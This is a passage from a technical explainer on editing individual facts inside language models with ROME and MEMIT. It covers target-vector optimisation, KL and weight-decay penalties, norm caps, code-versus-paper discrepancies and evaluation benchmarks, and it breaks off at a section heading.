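# Choosing the target vector when editing a fact in a language model: objectives, regularisation and side effects

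## How a fact is edited through one internal vector

Knowledge editing means changing a particular fact that a language model states, without retraining the whole model. Some of a model's facts become outdated after its training data ends, and retraining a large model to replace a few names is expensive. One family of methods, called locate-then-edit, makes the change through a single internal vector. These methods choose a location inside the network, search for a vector that, when inserted there, makes the model give the new answer, and then adjust the weights so that the model produces that vector on its own.

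Many vectors will change the model's answer to the desired one, but they can differ in how they affect other facts about the same subject, facts about similar subjects, and the fluency of the text.

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and MEMIT set the pattern for this family of methods. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, which edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which edits thousands together. Both methods treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in", the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is the city where it stands, and the object is Seattle, which the edit replaces with Paris.

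### From tokens to an answer

A language model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This prompt becomes "The", "Space", "Need", "le", "is" and "in". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2 XL and 28 in GPT-J, the two models that most early editing experiments used).

Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small two-layer network) works on one position at a time. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives; each adds its output to it. The running total at a position is the residual stream. Writing h for the residual stream after layer l, a for the attention output and m for the MLP output:

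hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position ("in") into a probability for every possible next token, and Seattle gets the highest.

In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The position of "le" is the first where the whole name is available, and the words "is in" come after it. So the vector at "le" can carry information about the tower but none about the question that follows. Attention then carries that information to later positions.

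Locate-then-edit methods usually intervene at the last subject token. The original reason came from an experiment called causal tracing. The experimenter adds random noise to the subject's starting vectors to lower the probability of the right answer, then restores one internal vector at a time to its clean value and records how much of that probability returns. On 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the vector at the last subject token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 of them. MLP outputs at that token accounted for much more of the effect than attention outputs did.

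Causal tracing is a weaker guide than this suggests. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J and then edited each of them at several layers. The strength of a fact's tracing effect at a layer explained under 2% of the variance in how well ROME's edit worked there. The last token of a name is also not always the important one. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the important token in the ROME paper's trace is "Mitsubishi".

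The better argument for editing at the last subject token is that edits work there. When Meng and colleagues applied ROME at other tokens, the edit either failed on rephrased prompts or damaged neighbouring facts. *Everything is Editable* (2024) reports the size of the effect on KEBench, a question-answering benchmark. Moving ROME's edit from the last subject token to the last token of the question cut accuracy from 77.9% to 44.1%, and from 68.4% to 23.6% on paraphrased questions. MEMIT's accuracy fell by about as much.

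### The MLP as a store

Inside the MLP, a first matrix expands the incoming vector, usually to four times its length, and a nonlinear function then acts on the result. In GPT-2 XL a vector of 1,600 numbers becomes one of 6,400. Call this expanded vector k, the key vector. A second matrix, W, brings it back to the original length:

m = Wk

ROME and MEMIT edit this second matrix. Both treat it as a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s in which a single matrix stores many pairs of keys and values, and multiplying the matrix by a key returns approximately the matching value. (These keys are different from the "keys" in attention.) On this view, multiplying the matrix by the Space Needle's key returns a vector carrying properties of the tower. This view is a hypothesis about how the model works, and an edit can succeed even if the hypothesis is incomplete.

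ROME computes the key by running the model on several short random texts that each end in the subject's name, then averaging k at the last subject token. It averages because k varies somewhat with the text before the name. The procedure doesn't use the relation, so ROME computes the key the same way whether the edit changes the Space Needle's location or its year of opening.

*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) measured this in GPT-J. When MEMIT edited two facts about the same subject, their keys pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity close to 1), and the first edit survived much less often than when the facts concerned different subjects. In effect, W stores one vector for the Space Needle, and any change to that vector is retrieved for every later question about the tower.

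### Step one: find the target vector

*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes the general framework as two steps. The first step optimises a vector that makes the new answer more likely, while the model's weights stay frozen. The second step integrates that vector into the parameters.

The search runs like this. The model processes "The Space Needle is in", and at the position of "le", in a chosen layer, the software intercepts the vector that the unedited model produces. This is the original activation. The software adds a shift δ to it and lets the rest of the computation run as normal. At the end it reads off the probability of Paris and computes the loss, −log P(Paris), which shrinks as that probability grows. Gradient descent then adjusts δ to lower the loss, and the cycle repeats, up to 20 times in ROME and 25 in MEMIT on GPT-J. Random snippets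 of text in front of the prompt keep the search from fitting one exact context. The result is the target vector:

target vector = original activation + δ

Without further constraints, this search optimises only the probability of Paris. ROME therefore adds a penalty for changing how the model describes the subject, and MEMIT caps the length of δ.

Nothing in the model has changed at this point. If the software stops intervening, the answer is Seattle again.

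ROME and MEMIT place the vector at different points. ROME searches for a new MLP output m, and MEMIT for a new state of the residual stream h. The difference is smaller than it looks. Within a layer, m is just one term of a sum, and the other two terms do not depend on it. Replacing m with m + δ therefore gives

hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + (mˡ + δ) = hˡ + δ

and the residual stream at that point moves by exactly the same δ. Everything downstream reads the residual stream, so a given shift has the same effect under either description. What does change is the yardstick. The vectors m and h generally differ in length, so a limit such as "no more than three quarters of the original activation" allows shifts of different sizes in the two cases.

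### Step two: change the weights

The second step looks for a small change Δ to W such that the subject's key now yields the target vector. It needs no search, because the best Δ has an exact formula. ROME requires the new matrix to hit the target exactly and, subject to that, to disturb the outputs for other keys as little as possible. With v* for the target vector, the answer is

Δ = (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

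The first bracket is the difference between the target vector and the vector that W currently produces. C is the uncentred covariance of the keys the layer normally receives, that is, the average of kkᵀ. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 key vectors sampled from Wikipedia text. The inverse of C reduces the change along directions that ordinary keys use heavily.

The formula also gives the side effects inside the edited layer. For any other key k′, the output of W moves by

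(v* − Wk) · (kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

which is the same gap vector multiplied by a single number. For another question about the Space Needle, k′ is nearly equal to k, the number is close to 1, and the prompt receives practically the whole shift. For an unrelated subject it should be near 0, and for a similar one it may fall somewhere between. So the second step decides how much of the shift each prompt gets, but every prompt gets a dose of the same vector, and that vector comes from step one.

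MEMIT has to store many facts at once, and it replaces the exact requirement with least squares, a compromise that minimises the total squared error over old and new facts together:

Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K are the keys of all the edited facts, and each matching column of R is the desired output minus the output that the old weights give. C₀ is the same kind of covariance as C, multiplied by a weight λ that sets how strongly the old associations count. Meng and colleagues used λ = 15,000 for GPT-J. Raising λ protected existing behaviour but made the edits less effective.

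MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It finds the target vector at the highest of these layers, then edits them from the bottom up. At each layer, it divides the remaining gap to the target equally among the layers not yet edited. It recomputes the activations after each edit because changing one layer affects all the layers above it.

When both methods edit a single fact in a single layer with the same target and covariance, MEMIT's update equals ROME's multiplied by s/(1 + s), where s = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. MEMIT's update therefore has the same direction but falls short of the target, and the gap shrinks as s grows.

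Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, compared the ROME and MEMIT updates on 1,000 facts, using a more stable variant of ROME and confining MEMIT to one layer. On GPT-J, both methods had an overall score of 92.34. On Llama-2 7B, ROME scored 91.69 and MEMIT 90.86. They explain that the key is itself an average, so hitting the target exactly for this approximate key helps little. The result makes the choice between these two updates an unlikely source of large differences. It doesn't prove that the target matters more than the update, because both methods search for their targets in much the same way.

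The target search also takes most of the computing time. For 10,000 facts in GPT-J, Meng and colleagues report about 6.5 hours for the target vectors and 0.9 hours for the weight updates, though they note that the searches are independent and could run in parallel.

### Measuring what an edit does

An edit has to change the right answers and leave the others alone. Four measures cover this:

| Measure | A test after the edit | Wanted answer |
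|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The Space Needle is in | Paris |
| Generalisation | Which city would you visit to see the Space Needle? | Paris |
| Neighbourhood specificity | Where is Pike Place Market? | Seattle |
| Same-subject specificity | In what year did the Space Needle open? | 1962 |

Efficacy is measured on the same prompt that the search optimised, so nearly every method scores well on it, and a high score alone is weak evidence of a good edit. In the ROME paper, ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J on the new statements reached 100% efficacy, but the share of neighbouring facts that passed their test fell from 83.0% to 10.3%.

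A fair test of same-subject specificity uses only facts that don't depend on the edited one. If the Space Needle were in Paris, it would also be in France, so an edited model that gives its country as "France" has not made a mistake. The year it opened is a better test because it doesn't depend on the location.

Most of the figures in this literature come from two datasets. One is CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for the ROME paper. It has 21,919 records, each with a false statement to insert, two rephrasings, ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, and some openings for free text. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, and its neighbours include the Turkish Red Crescent, which is also based in Ankara. The model gives the false statements a low probability before the edit, so a success is very unlikely to reflect something the model had already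 learned.

The neighbouring subjects in CounterFact share the edited subject's original answer, because Meng et al. expected damage to show up first on subjects that resemble the edited one.

CounterFact's standard scoring is lenient. An edit counts as effective if Paris becomes more probable than Seattle, even if a third word is more probable than both. A neighbour counts as intact if Seattle remains more probable than Paris, even if Seattle's probability has dropped a lot. Hase and colleagues used a stricter version that measures how far the probabilities move. The unedited model scores 83.0% on neighbours, which is a more sensible baseline for these scores than 100%.

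The older dataset, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), consists of questions with true answers, such as the year in which the Panzer 58, a tank, entered service. Each record has one question to edit, one rephrasing and one unrelated question, and a success means that the right answer is the model's top choice. The specificity test is coarse because the unrelated question can be about any topic. The one in the Panzer 58 record is about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off. In the ROME paper's tests on GPT-2 XL, every editing method scored between 23% and 25% on specificity, as did the unedited model. The test does detect severe damage, as when 10,000 successive ROME edits to GPT-J lowered the score from 27.0% to 0.9%.

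Neither dataset originally tested whether an edit changes other facts about the same subject. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) added such a test to CounterFact, called R-Specificity. In the paper's example, after ROME changes the footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to Britain, the model also gives British-sounding answers about his wife and his other relationships. Such an edit can still pass the tests for efficacy, generalisation and neighbourhood specificity.

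## ROME: optimising the vector while holding the subject's description steady

ROME scores each candidate vector on how probable it makes the new answer and on how much it changes the model's description of the subject. Later methods mostly kept this design. *DOW-KE* (2026) describes a search using the same two terms as the first step of ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a later method with a different weight update. The details of ROME's 2022 search therefore matter for later methods too, and several differ between the paper and the released code.

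### One run of the search

Suppose again that the edit moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris. The software first prepares the main prompt, "The Space Needle is in", both alone and after each of 20 short random texts that the model generates, ten with five tokens and ten with ten. It also prepares a separate prompt, "The Space Needle is a", to check the subject's description.

In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues intervened on the MLP output of layer 18, at the last subject token. The search then repeats a short cycle:

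1. Run all the prompts with the current shift δ in place. The shift starts at zero, so the first pass reproduces the unedited model.
2. Take −log P(Paris) for each version of the main prompt and average the results.
3. Compare the next-word probabilities on the description prompt with those of the unedited model, and add a penalty for any difference.
4. Stop if the total loss is below 0.05.
5. Otherwise, compute how the loss changes with each number in δ, and adjust δ with one step of Adam, a common form of gradient descent that scales the step separately for each number.

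If the loss never falls below 0.05, the software uses whatever vector it has reached by the 20th cycle.

Equation 4 of the ROME paper puts the objective in one line. Write z for the candidate vector, p for the main prompt, xⱼ for the random texts, o* for the new answer and p′ for the description prompt. The target vector is the z that minimises

L(z) = (1/N) Σⱼ −log P_z(o* | xⱼ + p) + λ · KL( P_z(· | p′) ‖ P(· | p′) )

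Here P is the unedited model's prediction, and P_z is its prediction when z replaces the MLP output at the last subject token. The number λ sets the weight of the KL penalty. (The printed equation leaves λ out, but the paper's appendix gives its value.)

Removing the random texts modestly lowered ROME's overall CounterFact score on GPT-2 XL, from 89.2 to 86.1, while using longer texts or more of them hardly changed it. Meng and colleagues report this test when describing how they compute the key vector, which uses the same kind of texts, so the test doesn't isolate the texts' effect on the search for the target vector.

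### Why the probability of the new answer is a poor guide

The model computes a score s for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. For Paris, the loss comes to

−log P(Paris) = log(1 + Σ exp(s_w − s_Paris))

where the sum runs over every other token w. Each term in the sum is positive, so the loss is never exactly zero. It is 0.69 when Paris has a probability of 50%, 0.05 at 95% and 0.01 at 99%. Widening the gap between Paris and the other tokens always lowers it further, and the expression has no finite minimum in the scores. In a real transformer, normalisation layers limit how large the scores can get, so the loss eventually flattens out. But where it flattens depends on the network's arithmetic and has nothing to do with how confident a model ought to be about a tower.

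Someone therefore has to choose when to stop the search. A loss threshold of 0.05 requires a probability of about 95% for Paris, even if the penalties are zero. Paris is already the most probable answer once it passes 50%, and usually well before that. A later method stops as soon as the new answer becomes the most probable.

ROME's edits make the model unusually confident in the new answer. After an edit, the new answer's probability exceeded the old answer's by an average of 97.9 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and 99.4 in GPT-J. On 1,000 facts that the unedited GPT-2 XL got right, it gave the right answer an average probability of only 27.0%. These measurements used different sets of prompts, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

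*Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) treats such high probabilities for the new answer as overfitting, and hypothesises that they are one reason models lose other abilities after many successive edits. That seems plausible, though a high probability doesn't by itself show damage elsewhere.

The loss also leaves the direction of the shift largely open. For a small shift, the change in the loss is approximately

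gᵀδ

where g is the gradient, a list of how strongly the loss responds to each number in the vector. Every shift with the same value of gᵀδ changes the loss by the same amount. In GPT-2 XL the vector has 1,600 numbers, so fixing this single value leaves 1,599 directions in which δ can vary freely. One of these shifts might change only the tower's city. Another might also make the tower older, French and made of iron. If both make Paris equally probable, they have the same loss, because nothing in the loss refers to the tower's other properties.

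Which of these candidates the search finds depends partly on the optimiser. Plain gradient descent would start by moving along g, the shortest way to a given small improvement. Adam divides each component of the gradient by a running estimate of its size, which leaves only the sign on the first step. Each of the 1,600 numbers therefore moves up or down by the learning rate of 0.5, however much it affects the probability of Paris, and the step has length 0.5 × √1600 = 20. The KL penalty has no effect until the second step, because it is at its minimum when δ is zero and so has no gradient there.

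### What one description prompt can protect

The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two sets of next-word probabilities. With q for the probabilities after the shift and p for those before it,

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(w) · log( q(w) / p(w) )

summed over all tokens w. It is zero if the shift leaves the prediction alone.

As a simplified example, consider Sonic Drift 2, a racing game made by Sega. Suppose that after "Sonic Drift 2 is a", the unedited model divides nearly all its probability equally between "racing" and "video". If a shift moves half of the total to "spreadsheet", which had a probability of one in a thousand, the divergence is about 2.8. If the shift moves everything onto "racing", the divergence is about 0.7. In this form, the penalty is much larger for adding an unlikely description than for losing an old one. *SUIT* (2025), a later editing method, swaps the two distributions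 in the divergence, which can make the penalty for losing a description far larger.

The prompt gives some protection to the kind of thing the subject is, as far as the next word reveals it. Meng and colleagues claim only that the term helps to preserve the subject's "essence". *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) goes further and describes it as preventing unintended changes to related knowledge, which one prompt can't do in general. The year the Space Needle opened, its height and its architect have almost no effect on the word that follows "The Space Needle is a", so a shift in the vector could change all of them while barely increasing the penalty. Tests on later benchmarks, including EVOKE, found considerable damage to other facts about the edited subject.

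The number of directions gives a rough idea of how much stays unprotected. For a small shift, the divergence is approximately

½ δᵀFδ

where the matrix F records how sensitive the prediction is to a shift in each direction. If the model puts almost all its probability on ten words, F is strong in at most nine directions. The other 1,591 or so in GPT-2 XL are nearly free. Real predictions spread over more than ten words, and ROME's shifts may be too long for this approximation, so the count is only indicative. Adding a second prompt would constrain more directions, but only those that matter to that prompt.

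### The paper's settings and the code's

The appendix of the ROME paper lists the search settings, but the released code has different values for two of them and computes some of the terms differently.

| | Paper | Released code |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Maximum number of steps | 20 | 20 |
| Stop when the loss is below | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| KL weight (λ) | 100 | 0.0625 |
| Weight-decay factor | 0.0015 | 0.5 |
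| How the vector enters the model | Replaces the MLP output | A shift added to the MLP output |
| Where the KL penalty applies | After "{subject} is a" | Directly after the subject's name |
| Norm cap | Not mentioned | Yes |

Later papers used the code's numbers and attributed them to the original paper. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) does this with the same 20 steps, and *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) does it with 50. Readers who see "the original settings" in this literature therefore have to check which settings the phrase refers to.

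The two KL weights differ by a factor of 1,600, so they restrict changes to the subject's description to very different degrees. The search stops early only when the total loss is below 0.05. With a weight of 100, this requires a divergence under 0.0005, so the description must stay practically fixed. With a weight of 0.0625, the search can stop early even with a divergence of almost 0.8. In the Sonic Drift 2 example, the shift that drops "video" altogether would add about 0.04 to the loss, and the search could still stop early. The code's default therefore only mildly favours the old description. It is uncertain which of the two weights produced the published results.

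Weight decay is a second penalty, on the size of the shift, and equation 4 doesn't include it. The paper gives only its factor. The code computes

weight decay = c · ‖δ‖ / ‖v₀‖²

where v₀ is the original activation, c is the factor and ‖ ‖ stands for length. This is unusual. Weight decay normally grows with the square of the length, as in the term λ‖δ‖² that *SUIT* gives, and a line with the squared form also stands in ROME's code, but commented out.

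Suppose the original activation has length 50, the shift has length 20 and c = 0.5. The code's penalty is then 0.004, while the squared form would give 200. Doubling the shift's length doubles the code's penalty to 0.008 and quadruples the squared form to 800. The gradient of the code's penalty has the same small magnitude at any shift length. In principle this gives the objective a finite minimum, because a longer shift always increases the penalty. In practice a gradient this small would seldom end the search before the loss threshold or the step limit did. The norm cap in the code sets a firmer limit, in proportion to the length of the original activation.

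A less visible difference is where the code measures the KL penalty. It runs the whole prompt "The Space Needle is a", but it uses the model's prediction at the last subject token, where it also inserts the shift. This prediction is for the word right after the name, and "is a" comes too late to affect it. Likely continuations of "The Space Needle" include "is", "was" and "in", which carry much less information about the subject than "tower" or "landmark" would.

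In the paper's version, the shift has to pass through attention to reach the position of "a", just as it does to reach the end of "The Space Needle is in". In the code's version, it acts directly on the prediction at its own position, so a shift could leave the predicted next word after the name almost unchanged and still alter much of what later positions take from the subject. The code's penalty therefore probably protects the subject's description less well than the equation suggests. There doesn't appear to be a published comparison of the two placements, and later papers that spell out the penalty, such as *SUIT* and *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, give the equation's version.

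The code also adds one shared shift to the MLP output under every random text, whereas the equation replaces that output with one fixed vector. The original output varies slightly with the surrounding text, so the shifted vector does too. This difference from the equation is likely to be small when the output varies little with context. At the end, the code adds the shift to the output it recorded on the main prompt to get the target vector.

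Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found a mismatch in the second step as well. The key vector appears several times in the formula for the weight update, but the code used the key averaged over random texts in some places and the key from the bare prompt in others. For certain facts, this made the update orders of magnitude too large, and a single edit could reduce the model to repeating one word. They had first looked for the cause in ROME's optimisation objective but did not find it there.

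Using the averaged key throughout removed these collapses. It also improved ordinary edits. Across 5,000 separate CounterFact edits to GPT-J, neighbourhood specificity rose from 75.8 to 80.6 and generalisation from 96.3 to 99.1, while efficacy fell slightly from 99.9 to 99.7. The correction did not change the objective used to find the target vector, so some of the damage to neighbouring facts in ROME's early results may have come from this error. Those results are therefore an unreliable measure of the quality of its target vectors.

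### Results in 2022, and essence drift

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact records with GPT-2 XL and 2,000 with GPT-J. They compared it with other methods, including two kinds of fine-tuning on the new statement. Plain fine-tuning changes the weights of one MLP layer until the statement is highly probable. Constrained fine-tuning also limits how far each weight may move.

| Model | Editor | Efficacy | Generalisation | Neighbourhood specificity |
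|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | None | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

ROME was a considerable advance at the time. Fine-tuning either changed facts about neighbouring subjects or failed on rephrased prompts, and ROME mostly avoided both problems. It lost 2.7 points of neighbourhood specificity on GPT-2 XL and 4.1 on GPT-J. Both models are small by today's standards, and the scores are for one edit at a time. The scores also don't cover other facts about the edited subject, which the KL penalty is supposed to help preserve.

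Meng et al. use the term essence drift for an edit that changes what kind of thing the subject is. They describe it as hard to detect with metrics but easier to spot by reading. The paper relies on samples of generated text to identify it, and gives two examples from GPT-2 XL.

The first edit placed Liberty Island in Scotland. After constrained fine-tuning, the model's description drifted to a university campus that was home to Edinburgh's medical school. After the ROME edit, the model still described an island, now surrounded by Loch Lomond, which fits the new location.

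The second edit changed the developer of Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft. This time ROME did drift, and in one sample the edited model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. In another, the model still described a game but named Playdead, a games studio, as the developer. Plain fine-tuning drifted almost every time, for instance to a Windows 8 application, and constrained fine-tuning produced text about a Windows 10 device. MEND, which uses a separately trained network to compute the weight change, did best at describing a game developed by Microsoft.

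Sonic Drift 2 is the harder case because a shift towards "Microsoft" may also bring in many associations with office software. Most of what GPT-2 XL learned about Microsoft probably concerned Windows and Office. ROME's penalty was meant to prevent this kind of change, but it didn't always succeed here.

GPT-J did better on the same edit. After ROME, it wrote about Microsoft planning an update for the game. Meng and colleagues suggest that the larger model has more capacity to preserve the subject's essence, but they give only a few hand-picked examples, which don't establish a difference between the models.

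A sample from the ROME paper's human evaluation shows a change that description prompts would probably miss. The edit changed Marián Hossa's sport from ice hockey to baseball. The edited model's text has him discussing his fastball, which follows from the edit, but it also calls him the first African-American in the big leagues, which doesn't. GPT-2 XL often invented things without any editing, so we can't be confident that ROME caused this error. Finding out would require asking the model the same questions about Hossa before and after the edit.

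Fifteen volunteers compared texts from ROME and constrained fine-tuning for 50 edits. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as the more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent. The two methods' automatic fluency scores were almost the same.

### Has anyone tested the KL penalty?

No published study appears to have removed ROME's KL penalty, or varied its weight, and measured the effect on the subject's other facts. Meng and colleagues tested the layer, the token and the random texts, but report no such test for the penalty. The claim that the penalty reduces essence drift therefore rests on the reasoning behind it. ROME drifted less than fine-tuning in the Sonic Drift 2 samples, but the methods differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence about the penalty's effect.

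The nearest experiment is in *MetaKE* (2026), which presents an editing method built on AlphaEdit. It tested seven initial KL weights between 0.008 and 0.5 on 2,000 zsRE edits to GPT-2 XL. The best weight depended on the facts being edited. With the full method, efficacy peaked at 0.0625 for one group of 400 edits and at 0.125 for another. The weight affects whether an edit succeeds, and the default in ROME's code is in a sensible range for making edits succeed.

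The comparison measured only efficacy, so it leaves open the more important question of whether the penalty protects everything else. It also didn't test a weight of zero, and the highest weight it tested was 1/200 of the one in the ROME paper. MetaKE refines its targets repeatedly, whereas ROME searches once, so the results may not carry over to ROME.

Other researchers have simply picked a value. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), which applied ROME to a small model trained on synthetic data, used a weight of 3, a learning rate of 0.001 and up to 500 steps. The two weights from 2022 were 0.0625 and 100. A useful experiment would try all three weights, and zero, on the same model and facts, then test the edited model on its subjects' other properties.

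## MEMIT: limiting how far the vector may move

MEMIT's printed objective contains only the probability of the new answer, without ROME's penalty for changing how the model describes the subject. The main constraint on the search is a norm cap, a hard limit on the length of the shift, which appears only in the paper's appendix. Such a limit matters more in MEMIT than in ROME because MEMIT writes thousands of shifts into the same weights, and their side effects can add up.

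### The target and its settings

Let h be the residual stream at the last subject token in the highest edited layer, which is layer 8 in GPT-J. Equation 16 of the MEMIT paper defines the target vector as

z = h + argmin_δ (1/N) Σⱼ −log P_{h+δ}(o* | xⱼ + p)

where p is the prompt, o* the new answer and xⱼ one of N random prefixes. Taken literally, the equation sets no stopping point, just like the likelihood term in ROME.

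MEMIT finds all its targets before it changes any weights, so no search can account for the other edits. If 5,000 edits each push a neighbouring fact slightly in the same direction, none of the searches will detect the combined effect.

On GPT-J, Meng and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.5 and capped the length of the shift at 3/4 of the original activation's length. On the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, they used 20 steps instead of 25 and a tighter cap of 3/10. They don't explain the difference, and their ablations vary the edited layers, the type of module and the weight λ in the weight update, but not the cap.

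Later papers also restrain MEMIT's vector with weight decay, which penalises its length, and a KL penalty. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* gives a weight-decay factor of 0.5 and a KL weight of 0.0625 for its MEMIT runs, with a cap of 0.75 on GPT-J and 0.9 on LLaMA-7B. *SUIT* uses the same two weights for all its locate-then-edit baselines, including MEMIT. These weights are the defaults in ROME's code, and the MEMIT appendix lists them only for ROME. The MEMIT baseline in later papers therefore generally has both penalties as well as a cap, although equation 16 shows none of them.

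### How the cap works

The software checks the length of the shift after every step of gradient descent. Su, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *μKE*, which extends this kind of editing to long answers, write out the rule. With c for the cap as a fraction of the original length:

- if ‖δ‖ ≤ c‖h‖, keep δ as it is
- if ‖δ‖ > c‖h‖, replace δ with δ · c‖h‖ / ‖δ‖

If the original activation has length 40 and the cap is 3/4, the shift can have length at most 30. If a step produces a shift of length 50, the software multiplies every number in it by 30/50 = 0.6, which reduces its length to 30 without changing its direction. A shift of length 29 would stay as it is.

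The cap also limits how far the target vector can turn away from the original activation. The largest possible angle is arcsin(c), which is about 49° for a cap of 3/4, 17° for 3/10 and 64° for 0.9. The angle is arguably the more informative way to compare caps, because later layers normalise the residual stream before they read it, which removes much of the information about its length.

For a single edit, the cap puts a limit on the damage elsewhere, because halving the shift halves the disturbance that any other prompt receives inside the edited layer. With many edits, the disturbance is a sum:

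Δk′ = Σᵢ aᵢrᵢ

Here k′ is the other prompt's key, rᵢ is the change that edit i requires in this layer, and aᵢ is the share of that change that reaches the other prompt. With 10,000 edits, each with a change of length 30 and a share of 0.001, the sum has a length of about 3 if the changes point in unrelated directions, because they mostly cancel. If they all point the same way, the sum has a length of 300, many times the length of the original activation. Real edits would fall between these extremes. Edits that move many different subjects to Paris could plausibly have similar directions, and a cap on each shift does not prevent that.

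### Why the cap disturbs Adam

Su and colleagues say that the repeated projection makes the optimisation harder because it changes the dynamics of Adam. Their method inserts several shifts at different positions in a long text. Optimising these shifts together worked less well than optimising them one after another, and they suspect the projection is the reason.

The arithmetic for GPT-J helps explain the remark. The model's residual stream has 4,096 numbers, so Adam's first step has length 0.5 × √4096 = 32, by the same calculation as for ROME. That step exceeds the limit of 30 in the example above, as it does the limit for any original activation shorter than about 43.

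Adam also keeps a running average of past gradients, which the projection leaves unchanged. After the projection pulls the shift back to the limit, this average can still push it outwards, so the next step may exceed the limit again. The projection then undoes much of each step, leaving mainly movement along the boundary.

This can also change the direction of the final shift. If the gradient stayed constant throughout the search, the best shift of length 30 would point directly opposite the gradient, with large changes to the numbers that matter most. Adam rescales each number separately, so with projection it would settle on a shift in which all 4,096 numbers change by the same amount, up or down. If the gradient's components follow a normal distribution, this shift achieves only about 80% of the best possible improvement for its length. Real gradients change during the search, and 25 steps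 may be too few to reach this state, so 80% is only a rough estimate.

### One penalty weight, three formulas

Later papers use a weight-decay factor of 0.5 in different formulas, so the factor alone does not determine the penalty. The table gives the penalty for a shift of length 30 and an original activation of length 40.

| Where the formula appears | Penalty | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
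| ROME's released code | 0.5 · ‖δ‖ / ‖h‖² | 0.009 |
| *Joint Knowledge Editing* | 0.5 · ‖δ‖ | 15 |
| *SUIT* | 0.5 · ‖δ‖² | 450 |

Raising the new answer's probability from 0.1% to 95% lowers the likelihood loss by about 6.9. A penalty of 0.009 is negligible beside that reduction, so it barely limits the shift. With a penalty of 15 or 450, leaving the model unchanged would give a lower total loss than a shift this long. Under the squared formula, even a shift of length 4 would add a penalty larger than the reduction in likelihood loss.

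The formulas give much closer values when the activations are short, and they nearly agree at an original length of 1, so the printed versions aren't necessarily wrong for every model. But if MEMIT's search computes the penalty as ROME's code does, the cap is the main limit on how far the vector moves. Reimplementing the method from a printed formula could therefore give a very different balance, even with the same factor of 0.5.

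### A worked example of the trade-off

A simplified model with one direction of movement shows what a length penalty does to an edit. Let t be the distance moved, in arbitrary units, and let the log-odds of the new answer be

log(p / (1 − p)) = −6 + 10t

Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, and −6 to about 0.25%. The search minimises

−log p + (μ/2)t²

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. The minimum lies where a small further movement would gain as much as it costs:

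10(1 − p) = μt

The edited model also has to answer other prompts. In this invented example, a rephrasing starts at the same log-odds, but they rise more slowly with t, as −6 + 8t. For another question, where the new answer would be wrong, the log-odds of that answer are −7 + 8t. The last three columns give the probability of the new answer.

| Penalty μ | Distance t | Edit prompt | Rephrasing | Question that should not change |
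|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.56 |

With μ = 20, the edit makes the new answer about 60 times as probable as before, but the model would still usually give a different one. Little else changes, so the edit would score well on specificity even though it failed.

With μ = 5, the edit works on the prompt used for the search but fails on the rephrasing, so measuring only efficacy would not reveal the failure.

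With μ = 0.5, the edited model gives the new answer to both prompts, but also to a question whose answer should not have changed.

A better setting exists in this example. The rephrasing passes 50% at t = 0.75 and the other question at t = 0.875, so any distance between the two, corresponding to a μ between about 0.7 and 2.4, gives the right result on all three prompts. If the other question responded exactly as the rephrasing does, no distance along this direction would separate them, so the search would need a different direction rather than a different penalty or cap on the distance.

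After Meng and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, efficacy was 98.9% and generalisation 88.6%, while neighbourhood specificity had fallen from 83.5% to 73.7%. Some edits were too narrow and others too broad, so changing the cap for all edits would probably help one group and hurt the other.

### What each restraint allows

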